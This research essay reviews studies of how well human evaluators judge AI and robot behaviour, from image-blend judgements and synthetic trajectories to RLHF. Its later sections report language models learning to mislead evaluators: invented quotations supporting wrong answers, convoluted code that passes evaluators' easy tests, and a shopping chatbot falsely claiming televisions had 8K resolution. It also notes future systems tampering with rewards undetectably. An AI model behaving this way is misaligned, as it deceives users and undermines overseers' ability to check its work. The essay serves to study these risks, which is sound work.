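In *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup* (2022), Collins, Bhatt and colleagues studied how people judge artificial images. They blended pairs of small photographs, such as a dog and an aeroplane, by averaging their pixels in different proportions. They told 81 people which two categories each blend came from and asked them to estimate the proportions. Participants' average confidence was 0.79 when one photograph made up 90% of the blend, 0.72 when it made up 75%, and 0.63 when the blend was even.

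The median estimate for even blends was close to even, but estimates varied widely from image to image. On average, people judged one even blend of a bird and a cat to be 99% bird, and one of a car and a bird to be 87% car. An image made from equal parts of two photographs may really look more like one of them, so these estimates are not exactly mistakes. The drop in confidence is better evidence that people find in-between cases hard, although it was confidence in their estimates of the proportions, not in a choice between two labels.

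Averaging the pixels of two images produces something like a double exposure. A generative network can make the change from one to the other look more natural. Huijser and van Gemert showed this in *Active Decision Boundary Annotation with Deep Generative Models* (2017) with rows of images that gradually turned from one class into another. They asked ten people to mark where the change happened in ten rows from each of three datasets.

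| Images | Rows in which people saw no change | Typical distance from the average mark |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers, 0 to 8 | 1 of 10 | 1 image |
| Handwritten digits, 0 to 8 | 2 of 10 | 4 images |
| Shoes and bags | 5 of 10 | 9 images |

Huijser and van Gemert blame the poor results for shoes and bags on the quality of the generated images, though these images were also more varied than the digits. In a separate test, they added artificial errors to a computer's marks. Marking the boundary stopped being better than ordinary labelling once the errors reached about four or five images. People disagreed about shoes and bags by much more than that.

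### Learning from people who cannot always answer

Theorists have studied what an algorithm can learn when the people labelling its examples sometimes decline to answer or answer wrongly. *Active Learning with Oracle Epiphany* (2016) considers people who decline difficult questions until they have seen enough cases to decide. It proves that the algorithm can still learn but must ask more questions, and that the number of extra questions depends on when people become able to decide.

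Wrong answers are harder to handle because they look just like right ones. *Learning with Unreliable Boundary Queries* (Blum, Chalasani and colleagues, 1997; work first presented in 1995) assumes that people may answer wrongly or say "don't care", but only near the boundary between two classes. It also assumes that no naturally occurring example falls in this zone.

The scale from 0 to 8 shows why these assumptions help. Suppose the true boundary is at b, and a person's answers are always right except within a distance w of it. The algorithm tracks a lower end that the person called "0" and an upper end that they called "8". The lower end can't be above b + w, because the person would have correctly called any image beyond that point an 8. For the same reason, the upper end can't be below b − w. As the two ends come together, they must meet between b − w and b + w. The algorithm may put the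 boundary in the wrong place, but only inside this unreliable zone. No natural image falls there, so it will still label every natural image correctly.

Blum and colleagues proved a similar result for a harder problem, in any number of dimensions, where an example belongs to a class only if it is on the correct side of two flat boundaries. They also proved one for some types of logical formula.

The guarantee fails if people make mistakes far from the boundary, as they might with an image that resembles no character. It also assumes that natural examples don't fall where people's judgements are unreliable. That assumption may be reasonable for handwriting, but an agent in training produces its own behaviour, and could start producing behaviour that people can't judge reliably.

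Awasthi and colleagues instead let their algorithm ask only about real examples with at most a few features changed. They imagine an algorithm that learns to diagnose a disease from patient records. A doctor may see only gibberish in a record the algorithm invents from scratch, but can probably make sense of a real record with a few changed entries.

Changing even one feature can reveal a lot. Suppose each example is a list of zeros and ones, and its label depends on whether an unknown subset of the features contains an odd number of ones. The subset is notoriously hard to learn from random examples if some labels are wrong. But if the algorithm can flip one feature of a real example and ask for the new label, it can test the features one at a time. The correct label changes if the feature belongs to the subset and stays the same otherwise. The algorithm can repeat each test on other examples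 to correct for wrong labels.

Under standard assumptions from cryptography, Awasthi and colleagues prove that allowing more changes to each example always makes the method more powerful. Limiting the changes to keep examples realistic therefore reduces what the algorithm can learn. Their main results also assume that changing one feature never makes an example vastly rarer. Patient records can violate this assumption, since changing "female" to "male" in a pregnant patient's record produces a combination that a doctor would take for a clerical error.

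Settles describes a simpler remedy, which is to collect real, unlabelled examples and ask for labels on the most informative ones. In a test on sorting baseball messages from hockey messages, this gave 81% accuracy after 30 labels, compared with 73% when examples were chosen at random. In work on query learning, Freund, Seung and colleagues point out that real examples, unlike invented ones, also carry information about which inputs occur.

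### Composing behaviour for people to judge

Real examples are less useful when the important cases are accidents, because an agent would have to cause some accidents before anyone could label them. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) instead use a learned simulation to generate behaviour for people to judge. They call their method ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization).

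The first step is to record an agent moving around, usually at random, and train a generative model on the recordings. The model estimates how likely a trajectory τ is:

p(τ) ∝ p(s₀) · p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) · p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) · …

Here s₀ is the starting situation, and each later term is the probability that action a in one situation leads to the next. The formula doesn't include the probability that the agent would choose those actions. A trajectory can therefore score well even if no sensible agent would behave that way, as long as its start is ordinary and each action has a plausible result.

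ReQueST then searches for the trajectory that maximizes J(τ) + λ log p(τ), where J measures how informative a person's labels would be. J has four versions, each of which produces different questions.

| Version of J | What the search looks for | Example from a racing game |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Behaviour on which several reward models disagree | The car drives to the edge of the road and slows down |
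| High reward | Behaviour that the reward model scores highly | The car follows the road and takes a turn |
| Low reward | Behaviour that the reward model scores poorly | The car leaves the road as quickly as possible |
| Novelty | Behaviour unlike anything already labelled | The car stays still |

The number λ sets how heavily a trajectory is penalised for being unrealistic. Suppose an ordinary trajectory has J = 2 and log p = −10, while a strange one has J = 5 and log p = −40. If λ is zero, the strange one scores higher, 5 to 2. If λ is 0.1, both score 1, and at any higher value the ordinary one scores higher. The limit on exaggeration in legible motion and the penalties that keep a trained policy close to known behaviour have a similar purpose, but λ affects only the questions that people see.

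The user labels each step of the chosen trajectories as good, unsafe or neutral. The algorithm retrains the reward models on these labels and generates new questions, and the cycle repeats until the user is satisfied. The agent acts in the real environment only after that, using the simulation to plan actions with a high predicted reward.

### How realistic should the questions be?

Reddy and colleagues compared values of λ on three tasks. In the first, recognizing handwritten digits, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9 and the test contained only 0 to 4, but the generative model had been trained on all ten. An intermediate value of λ worked best.

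The second task was to reach a goal on a square map without entering a trap. The agent started far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. The researchers designed the task to favour λ = 0 and tried only the two extreme values of λ. As they expected, λ = 0 did better. Each question showed a single move from the starting point. With λ = 0, that move could be an impossibly long jump to anywhere on the map, including the trap.

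In the racing game, the best setting was λ = ∞, where the search could choose the car's actions but the generative model determined what happened next. Training and test situations were alike in this game, so the agent had less to gain from labels for situations it would never meet.

No people took part in this comparison, so it does not measure how well people can judge unrealistic behaviour. For the two tasks with an agent, a program labelled the behaviour according to the true reward, so an impossible jump into the trap was as easy to label as an ordinary step. For the digits, the program compared each image with labelled examples and always named a digit, even if a person would have seen only a smudge. People would presumably make more mistakes as the questions became less realistic, so the best value of λ for them could be higher.

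The researchers' experience with the racing game also suggests that a likelihood penalty may not be enough. At first, their search produced incomprehensible trajectories even when λ was high. The trajectories became clearer when the researchers started from real recorded situations and represented each next step as a mixture of outcomes predicted by the generative model. A trajectory that a model rates as likely can therefore still be hard for a person to follow.

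### A test with human contractors

In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried ReQueST with real people. Their agent had to collect up to three apples in a simulated arena. In one version, it could fall off the edge. In another, it had to avoid two red blocks, because moving them would interfere with its reward signal.

Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena as safely as they could, and the researchers trained a video simulation on the recordings. The simulation then generated clips from the agent's point of view. For each clip, a contractor drew a curve showing how well the agent was doing at every moment, from −10 near a danger to 10 very close to an apple. The first round had 500 clips of random behaviour. The second had 200 clips that the current reward model scored very high or very low. In each round,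 a single contractor drew all the curves.

In the version with the edge, the ReQueST agent collected two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent collected all three, but fell off more than 900 times while learning, even in its best case. ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls during training, all of them mistakes by the contractors who explored the arena. In the version with the blocks, only the ReQueST agent learned the task, because the standard agent moved the blocks to get a permanently high reward.

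The simulated video was often hard to interpret. Apples shimmered in and out of view, and long clips sometimes became a jumble of colours. The instructions told contractors to draw 0 if a clip was too blurry to follow, but 0 was also the score when no apple was in view, so the reward model could not distinguish clips that contractors couldn't judge from clips in which nothing was happening. If a blurry clip showed the agent going over the edge, it would get a 0 instead of a −10.

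Rahtz and colleagues report that poor image quality made the feedback worse. Contractors struggled to judge distances consistently, and the blur made this harder. But the experiment can't show how quickly people's accuracy falls as behaviour becomes less realistic, because the researchers never varied realism deliberately. As in the racing game, the search could change only the agent's actions, and the simulation determined the consequences.

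To test this directly, researchers could generate trajectories at several values of λ in an environment where they know the correct labels, then count people's mistakes at each value. A developer could use the results to penalise trajectories that people are likely to misjudge, instead of penalising unlikely trajectories.

### What strange cases can reveal

Asking only about realistic behaviour would also have a drawback, because such behaviour may never expose a serious fault. On the map with the trap, methods that learned only from the agent's real movements in training never found an unsafe location, and the resulting agents failed 75% of the time in the test. ReQueST generated questions about places that the agent had not visited, learned to recognize every unsafe location, and produced an agent that never entered the trap.

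Questions about unrealistic behaviour also exposed an error in the reward model. The first demonstrations went up and to the right towards the goal, and the reward model wrongly predicted that continuing past the goal would be even better. When ReQueST searched for behaviour with high predicted reward, it therefore generated positions in the far corner of the map. The simulated user labelled them neutral, which corrected the error before the agent could act on it.

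Important events can be rare even when they are realistic. Of the 500 random clips in each version of the apple task, only about ten showed the agent eating an apple. Rahtz and colleagues also tried simpler feedback, in which contractors only marked moments as good, unsafe or neutral. With so few good moments to learn from, the agent barely managed to eat one apple consistently.

The advantage of invented behaviour depends on what the agent will face later. When Reddy and colleagues ran tests on the digit and map tasks in the same conditions as training, learning from real examples worked at least as well as ReQueST.

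The strange cases that helped most were also very easy to judge. A jump across the map may be impossible, but anyone can see whether it ends in the trap. Other cases are easy to understand but hard to decide. One example from Reddy and colleagues is a runaway train that will hit several people unless the driver diverts it towards one. Someone may hesitate because the moral question is difficult. This kind of hesitation can help users decide when to stop giving feedback. Reddy and colleagues suggest that they can stop when the reward model's most uncertain cases seem truly ambiguous to them as well.

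People can correct a reward model in this way only if they can recognize what is wrong with the behaviour. Rahtz and colleagues assume that people can recognize unsafe situations, which was reasonable in tasks involving a cliff edge and two red blocks. They warn that this assumption may not hold for future AI systems, which could tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't detect.

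## Do people give better feedback when an agent's intent is easy to read?

Legible motion helps people guess a robot's goal early, and it might also help them notice early that the goal is wrong. If so, developers could help evaluators stay able to judge agents by making the agents move in ways that reveal their intentions. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested this idea with a robot arm and 60 people from a university community in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025).

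### Correcting a robot arm

The arm had to put coloured shapes into holes of the same colour. Each participant supervised 64 trials and could take hold of the arm at any time to guide it to the right place. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that they would earn extra money for successful trials. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full payment.

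Left alone, the strong robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and the weak robot in 25%. Half of the failures ended in a hole of the wrong colour, and the other half ended near the right hole but not in it. The arm also moved in one of three styles: legible, predictable (short and efficient) or illegible (setting off towards goals it would not visit). Ten people supervised each of the six combinations.

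Legible motion did not significantly affect how accurately people judged whether the robot needed correcting, although Wang and colleagues had expected it to help. They also expected people to trust the strong robot too much and miss its failures, and to interrupt the weak robot when it was about to succeed, but the opposite happened.

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
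| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Misjudged trials, as a share of all trials | 9.0% | 8.1% |

The last row can be calculated from the other two and the robots' success rates. People misjudged about as many trials with either robot, but they missed failures four times as often with the weak robot. Missed failures are more harmful for training than unnecessary corrections, because a learning algorithm may treat an uncorrected failure as correct behaviour, while an unnecessary correction still shows the robot a right answer.

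### Why clearer motion made little difference

People corrected the arm late. With legible motion, they stepped in when the strong robot had 16% of its path left on average and the weak robot had 4%. With predictable motion, the figures were 14% and 5%. By then, almost any style of movement shows where an arm is going, so the early clues in a legible path may have added little. Legibility also can't do much to help people spot a near miss, because an arm that will narrowly miss the right hole moves almost like one that will hit it. Legibility might help more in tasks where a late correction is impossible.

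The experiment could also have missed a real effect, since only 20 people saw each style. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they treated trials as independent when analysing the timing and effort of corrections. One person's corrections tend to resemble each other, so those results look more certain than they are. The error rates avoid this problem because the analysis used one rate per participant.

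Legibility did affect one thing, the relationship between effort and precision. When people corrected the weak robot's predictable motion, those who pushed harder tended to be slightly more precise (a correlation of 0.18). When they corrected its legible motion, effort and precision were almost unrelated (0.01), a significant difference (p = 0.0075). Some learning algorithms assume that people trade effort for precision, so legible motion could make corrections slightly harder for these algorithms to interpret.

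### The benefit of the doubt

Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect a lot from a strong robot and correct it at the first sign of trouble, but give a weak robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. The timing of the corrections fits this explanation.

This is a strange way to supervise, though, because before the arm moves, the weak robot has a 75% chance of failing and the strong one has a 25% chance. Someone trying to make as few mistakes as possible would need much less evidence to correct the weak robot than the strong one, but the participants seem to have needed more.

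Tiredness probably doesn't explain why people missed more of the weak robot's failures. They corrected that robot more than twice as often and had to push it each time, which may have tired them. But tiredness should have made them miss more failures in the second half of the experiment, and they missed more in the first (p = 0.0095). Practice didn't eliminate the difference between the robots either. Over the last 32 trials, people still missed 8.2% of the weak robot's failures and 0.8% of the strong robot's.

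These results may not extend to very reliable agents. The strong robot still failed often enough to keep people alert, but someone watching a robot that fails once in a thousand trials may stop paying attention.

People's expectations of a robot also make it harder to learn from the timing of their corrections. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, found that the timing of a person's correction helps a robot quickly infer the person's goal but adds little to a precise estimate of it. If people step in sooner with robots they consider competent, the same early correction could indicate a serious error by a weak robot or a trivial one by a strong robot.

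### Praise depends on what the agent did before

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, had already found that people gave more generous feedback when they expected less of the agent, in a task where its intent was obvious. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. Participants rated every step on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels such as scolding and treats.

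The researchers told each participant that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and scripted its first two walks to match. Bad dogs walked straight across the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route. On the third walk, every dog took the alright route, so all participants rated the same first step.

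People gave that step an average of +9.8 if their dog had been bad, −18.3 if it had been alright and −10.8 if it had been good. The first average differed significantly from the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other.

MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people's feedback measures an action's advantage, meaning how much better it is than what the agent usually does:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s).

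Q^π(s, a) is the total future reward to expect if the agent takes action a in situation s and then follows its policy π. V^π(s) is the total to expect if it follows π for that first action too. The advantage of the action is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s). Suppose three actions are worth 0, 5 and 10 points. If the agent nearly always chooses the worst one, the middle action has an advantage of about 5. Once the agent nearly always chooses the best one, the same action has an advantage of about −5. An algorithm that assumes people always rate an action the same way would average the two ratings and conclude that the action is neither good nor bad.

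The researchers built an algorithm called COACH that treats feedback as an advantage. One of them used it to teach a small wheeled robot five behaviours, each in under two minutes. An older algorithm, TAMER, which does not account for a changing policy, learned only the three simpler behaviours and tended to forget them. The review *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also concludes that an advantage represents such feedback better than an ordinary reward does.

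The dog experiment doesn't fit the theory perfectly. A dog that repeats its alright behaviour is neither improving nor getting worse, so its step should have received feedback of about zero, but it received the lowest average feedback. People may have judged the dog against both its past behaviour and a fixed standard, since it still wasn't taking the shortest route.

People's standards may also shift during a long training session. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined live scores that 50 people had given to agents learning three video games. In the two games that required more exploration, similar behaviour received very different scores. Ji and Chen attribute this to people rewarding an agent for trying things early on and later expecting it to succeed. Inattention could also produce some of this variation, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that standards changed.

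The remedy is to compare only scores that a person gave within the same five seconds, and to treat small differences as ties. If the person has become ten points stricter since the session began, all the scores in that window are ten points lower, but the differences between them are unchanged. Comparing clips in RLHF has the same benefit when people judge both clips by the same standard.

### Preferences depend on what the agent might do next

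When evaluators compare two clips, their answers can still depend on their beliefs about risk. Suppose one clip shows a car taking a short road along a cliff and another shows it taking a longer, safer road. The cliff road saves time worth 2 points, and a fall would lose 100. An evaluator who thinks the car would fall 1% of the time should prefer the cliff road, and one who thinks it would fall 5% of the time should prefer the longer road, even if they agree completely about what the clips show and where the car is going.

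Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, built this into a model of people's choices. The chance that an evaluator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(S₁ − S₂))), where S = Σ γᵗ A^π_belief(sₜ, aₜ).

The formula has the same form as the standard one for reward models, but replaces the rewards in each clip with advantages. Those advantages depend on π_belief, the policy that the evaluator imagines the agent will follow. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and α measures how reliably people choose the clip with the higher score.

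Dandekar and colleagues then asked how much a wrong belief could cost. They define the ideal belief as one that leads to the best policy training can produce from a given set of comparisons. If an evaluator's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal estimate by δ, the trained policy's expected return J satisfies

J(with the evaluator's belief) ≥ J(with the ideal belief) − δ / (1 − γ).

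With γ = 0.95, an error of 1 point can cause a loss of up to 20 points, because in the worst case the agent spends all its time in the situation that the evaluator misjudged. If it spends only a tenth of its discounted time there, the limit falls to 2 points. When there are several errors, the general bound uses the largest.

The proof assumes that each clip shows a single step, that people always choose the option they believe is better, and that the policy is a simple table that matches all their choices. Dandekar and colleagues also derive a bound for inconsistent choices. Neither result covers neural networks, where an error about one situation can change behaviour in others.

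Assuming that the agent will act perfectly can therefore be a mistake. In a simulation, an agent crossed a grid with cliffs but moved at random some of the time, and a program acted as the evaluator. When half of the agent's moves were random, labels based on an assumption of perfect control led to an average return of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the true level of randomness. But when a tenth of its moves were random, assuming perfect control led to a higher average return, 3.11 compared with 1.47. Assuming the true level gave the best result at three of the four levels tested.

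### Changing people's minds with one video

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's preferences depend on such beliefs by showing participants pairs of clips of a simulated self-driving car. The car always drove legally, but in one clip it saved time, for example by overtaking a slow vehicle, and in the other it was more cautious. Before judging 15 pairs, some participants saw a video of the car driving well, some saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither.

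People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. This means that in random pairs with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would prefer more cautious driving 31 percentage points more often than the other person would. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

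The researchers recruited 259 people, but the final analysis included only 46 per group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence. Seeing a crash may also have made people more nervous about driving in general. When asked to write about what the car still needed to learn, people who had seen the crash described its abilities less favourably, which suggests that their beliefs about this car had changed too.

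Making the agent's intent easy to read in the clips would not remove this influence. Two viewers may both understand that the car intends to overtake and still disagree about whether training should encourage overtaking.

### Which behaviour should people see?

Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators representative runs of the current policy to give them an accurate idea of what it can do. They warn that a selection of runs that hides failures would manipulate people's answers. Even an honest demonstration can mislead if it shows too narrow a range of situations.

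In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls and avoided lava on a grid. After each of five rounds, a program chose a new policy that agreed with their corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and decided which to keep. The researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse. In a control group that received every update automatically, only 65% of updates improved the agent's average score across 18 boards.

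Some participants saw the old and updated policies on the board where they had just given corrections. This demonstration was easy to follow and helped them judge whether the agent had improved on that board. But when an update made the agent worse across the 18 boards, they correctly kept the old policy only 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. In the same situation, participants who saw the board where the two policies' scores differed most kept the old policy 72.7% of the time.

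Despite this difference, participants were almost equally satisfied with the two kinds of demonstration, giving them overall ratings of 4.98 and 4.90. People who saw the familiar board agreed more strongly that the demonstrations had helped them see how their feedback changed the agent (5.06 against 4.55).

The better demonstrations depended on the game's true scoring rule, which the program used to find the most revealing board. Developers use human feedback largely because they don't have such a rule. They could instead look for situations in which the two policies act most differently, but Solomon and colleagues did not test whether that works as well.

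### When people are only half watching

Participants in these experiments were mostly free to concentrate on the agent. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, studied people who had something else to do. Participants repeatedly walked down a two-metre-wide hallway while a robot came the other way. In the first study, 45 people each encountered five versions of the robot. In the second, another 45 encountered three versions while listening to a recording and answering questions about it on a phone.

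The first study showed that a robot can make the wrong part of its intent clear. One version made its destination as clear as possible, but in a hallway the destination is already obvious. People needed to know which side the robot would pass on. Three other versions signalled this, and two of them also adapted to the person's movements.

When a person and a robot passed each other, the researchers measured how long before the moment they were closest the two were on course to pass at a comfortable distance. A longer time suggests that people understood sooner how the robot would pass.

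| Version of the robot | Attentive people | Distracted people |
|---|---|---|
| Signals its destination | 0.08 s | not tested |
| No deliberate signal | 0.28 s | 0.81 s |
| Signals a fixed, randomly chosen side | 1.22 s | not tested |
| Signals a side and adapts it to the person | 1.16 s | 1.78 s |
| Reinforces the side that is emerging (Social Momentum) | 1.63 s | 2.35 s |

Signalling which side the robot would pass on helped even when people were distracted. They also walked more smoothly beside the Social Momentum robot than beside the one that gave no deliberate signal.

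Attentive people rated the two adaptive robots as more competent than the robot with no deliberate signal, but distracted people's ratings of the robots did not differ significantly. A developer who trained only on the distracted people's ratings would have had little reason to prefer the adaptive robots, even though they were easier to walk past.

Goyal and colleagues tested directly whether distraction changed the differences between robots and found no evidence that it did on any measure, so the evidence that distraction itself weakened the ratings is limited. They chose the timing measure after the first study. The adaptive robots also did more to get out of people's way, so clearer signals were not their only advantage. The robot that chose its side at random gives better evidence about the effect of signalling alone. All the robots moved at only 0.33 metres per second, which gave people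 plenty of time to react.

### Clear movements towards the wrong result

People can mistake a robot's failure for a success even when its intent would be plain to someone who knows the task. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed people videos of a robot that had to put a disposable water bottle in the bin. In one version, the robot smoothly picked up a reusable thermos and threw it away instead. Of the people who saw this, 42% thought the robot had succeeded.

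Participants also bet money on whether the robot would succeed next time, and the researchers combined each bet with the person's confidence into a score from −5 to 5. The average score fell by 3.4 points after the robot fumbled the bottle but rose by 0.2 after it threw away the thermos. The evidence for a difference between types of failure was weak after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). Even so, the 42% who mistook a failure for a success had presumably followed the movement easily. They either did not notice or did not mind that the object was wrong.

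Legible behaviour is therefore unlikely to keep evaluators competent by itself. It can help them see sooner what an agent is about to do, which matters when they have to react quickly. They still need to check the result and know how the agent behaves elsewhere. Their verdict will also depend on what they expect of the agent, so the same trajectory can fall inside a person's competence region when they think the agent is strong but outside it when they think it is weak. Developers who measure evaluators' errors should use agents about as capable as the one in training, and measure again as that agent improves.

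## Does training for human approval move behaviour beyond what people can judge?

The simulated robot hand that hovered in front of a ball and only seemed to grasp it came from research by OpenAI and DeepMind. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge.

The flat view probably did little harm early in training, because a hand that moves at random rarely ends up in the one place where it looks successful, but training made the hand go there often.

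### Why training keeps the errors that people miss

When a model is trained for human approval, an error that evaluators miss earns the same reward as a correct answer. Suppose the model gives correct answers, obvious errors and hidden errors, and each round of training makes each kind more common in proportion to how often people approve it.

| | How often people approve it | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
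|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 90% | 50% | 77.6% | 82.7% |
| Obvious errors | 10% | 40% | 6.9% | 0.8% |
| Hidden errors | 90% | 10% | 15.5% | 16.5% |
| False-positive rate | | 26% | 65% | 86% |

The evaluators now miss 86% of the model's errors, up from 26%, because training has removed most of the errors they could see. The model has still improved a great deal, and the evaluators are as good as before.

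People approve correct answers and hidden errors equally often, so there are still five correct answers for every hidden error. In real training this ratio can rise or fall, depending on which kind of answer is easier for the model to learn. A model that cannot learn to solve a task can still gain approval by making its errors harder to spot, without giving more correct answers.

The argument depends on some errors being easier to miss than others, which Dong and colleagues found in their study of teaching videos. They planted wrong ratings, and experts caught 55% of those that were four points off but only 29% of those that were two points off.

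For training to produce errors that people miss, the reward model must also share people's blind spots. A policy may instead exploit a flaw in the reward model that people don't share, as with the repeated word fragments that any reader would reject. Only tests with people can settle whether training leads to errors that fool both them and the reward model.

### An experiment with questions and programs

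In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured people's errors in judging a model's output before and after RLHF, using two tasks with known right answers. In one, the model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the problem's unit tests (34 on average), which run the program on sample inputs and check the results.

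Both models had 7 billion parameters and were first trained to imitate examples of good work. For the question-answering task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments in that task. The other, more general one was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two chatbots.

Because the researchers had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, they observed their evaluators in a pilot study. The evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded a program whenever it passed the two easiest of its official tests.

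After training, 35 people with experience in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge each answer and could see the passage. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and nobody saw the same question twice.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
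|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, in percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| False-positive rate, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases, and with the general reward it fell by 1.8 points. Wen and colleagues calculated the false-positive rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the trained model failing on different questions.

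Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so the increase didn't come from a few gullible people. Evaluators didn't put in less effort either. On programs they spent slightly longer (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, and on questions they used the full three minutes both times.

Before training, the evaluators were already wrong about 40% of the time on questions and 31% on programs, compared with the 50% they would get by tossing a coin. If their competence region allows an error rate of something like 5%, most of this work was probably outside it from the start. The experiment therefore shows that training made people's judgement worse on work they already judged badly, but not that it moved a model out of a region where people judged it well.

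### How the outputs changed

On the reading questions, the model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, the evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent and their fallacies were subtler. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access journals with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. Evaluators also approved more of the wrong answers with complete confidence after RLHF.

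The incorrect programs became harder to read. They had fewer helper functions (short, named pieces of code that each do one job) and more complicated branching. They also contained fewer of the mistakes that evaluators looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

For one problem, the program the model wrote before RLHF passed 58.3% of the official tests, and its mistake was inside a clearly named helper function, where people could easily find it. The program it wrote after RLHF passed only 26.8%, but its nested loops were so hard to follow that the evaluators gave up on tracing the logic and wrote their own tests instead, all of which the program passed.

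### Was the training realistic?

This last result is less surprising because the researchers trained the model to pass easy tests and then had people judge its programs with easy tests. Still, the artificial reward was a good imitation of these ten evaluators with ten minutes each. It agreed with human verdicts about as well as people agreed with each other (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63), and better than true correctness did (0.49). Imitating evaluators who wrote harder tests would have required a different reward, and those evaluators might have caught more errors.

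Wen and colleagues also repeated the training with true correctness as the reward, and tested the results on 160 of the 250 questions in each task. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less than before. So how much reinforcement learning misleads people depends on what it rewards, although a model trained only to be correct may produce work that is hard to check.

A more serious objection came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), who had planned to build on the experiment and examined its code. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, reports that the reward models for the reading questions did not receive the passage, so they could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it. The policy received only about the first 480 tokens of the passage during training. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o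 to compare the shortened passages with the originals, and it judged that about 88% of the shortened passages lacked the information needed to answer the question.

This matters for the selection argument because the model usually had no way to work out the right answer, so almost the only way to earn more reward was to argue better for a guess. When the critics ran the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

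They then fixed these problems and repeated the training with the general reward. This time, both the policy and the reward model saw the whole passage. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

The critique attributes the original pattern entirely to the missing information, but in one of its own tests, accuracy did not fall even when that information was missing. The researchers kept the new model and prompts but withheld most of the passage again, and accuracy stayed close to chance. The new model or the new prompts were therefore enough to stop the decline. Accuracy can also stay flat while arguments become more convincing, which is what Wen and colleagues were worried about.

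Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with human evaluators, so we don't know whether people would have missed a larger share of the answers that were still wrong (28%). As the example with hidden errors shows, a model can become more accurate while its remaining errors become harder to catch.

An earlier version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say that many developers shorten texts during training, and that they hid the passage from the reward model to represent people who have no time to check a long source. The second point is partly reasonable, since few people can read 5,000 tokens carefully in three minutes. But people can still read some of the passage in that time, whereas the reward model received none of it, and the original paper had presented its training as standard practice.

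The results for programs have held up better. The training setup truncated about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code. The critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has happened in real products trained on users' reactions. They question how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF, and the reading experiment can no longer show that.

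### Advice that people like until they see the result

In a later experiment, Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, with people playing the shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper had to ask it about them. For instance, a shopper might need a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer had it.

During training, a larger language model played the shopper and compared conversations. In one version it judged them right after the purchase decision, and in the other it was first given the outcome of the purchase. With immediate judgments, satisfaction rose steadily through training while the real value of the advice fell. One chatbot trained this way told a shopper that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

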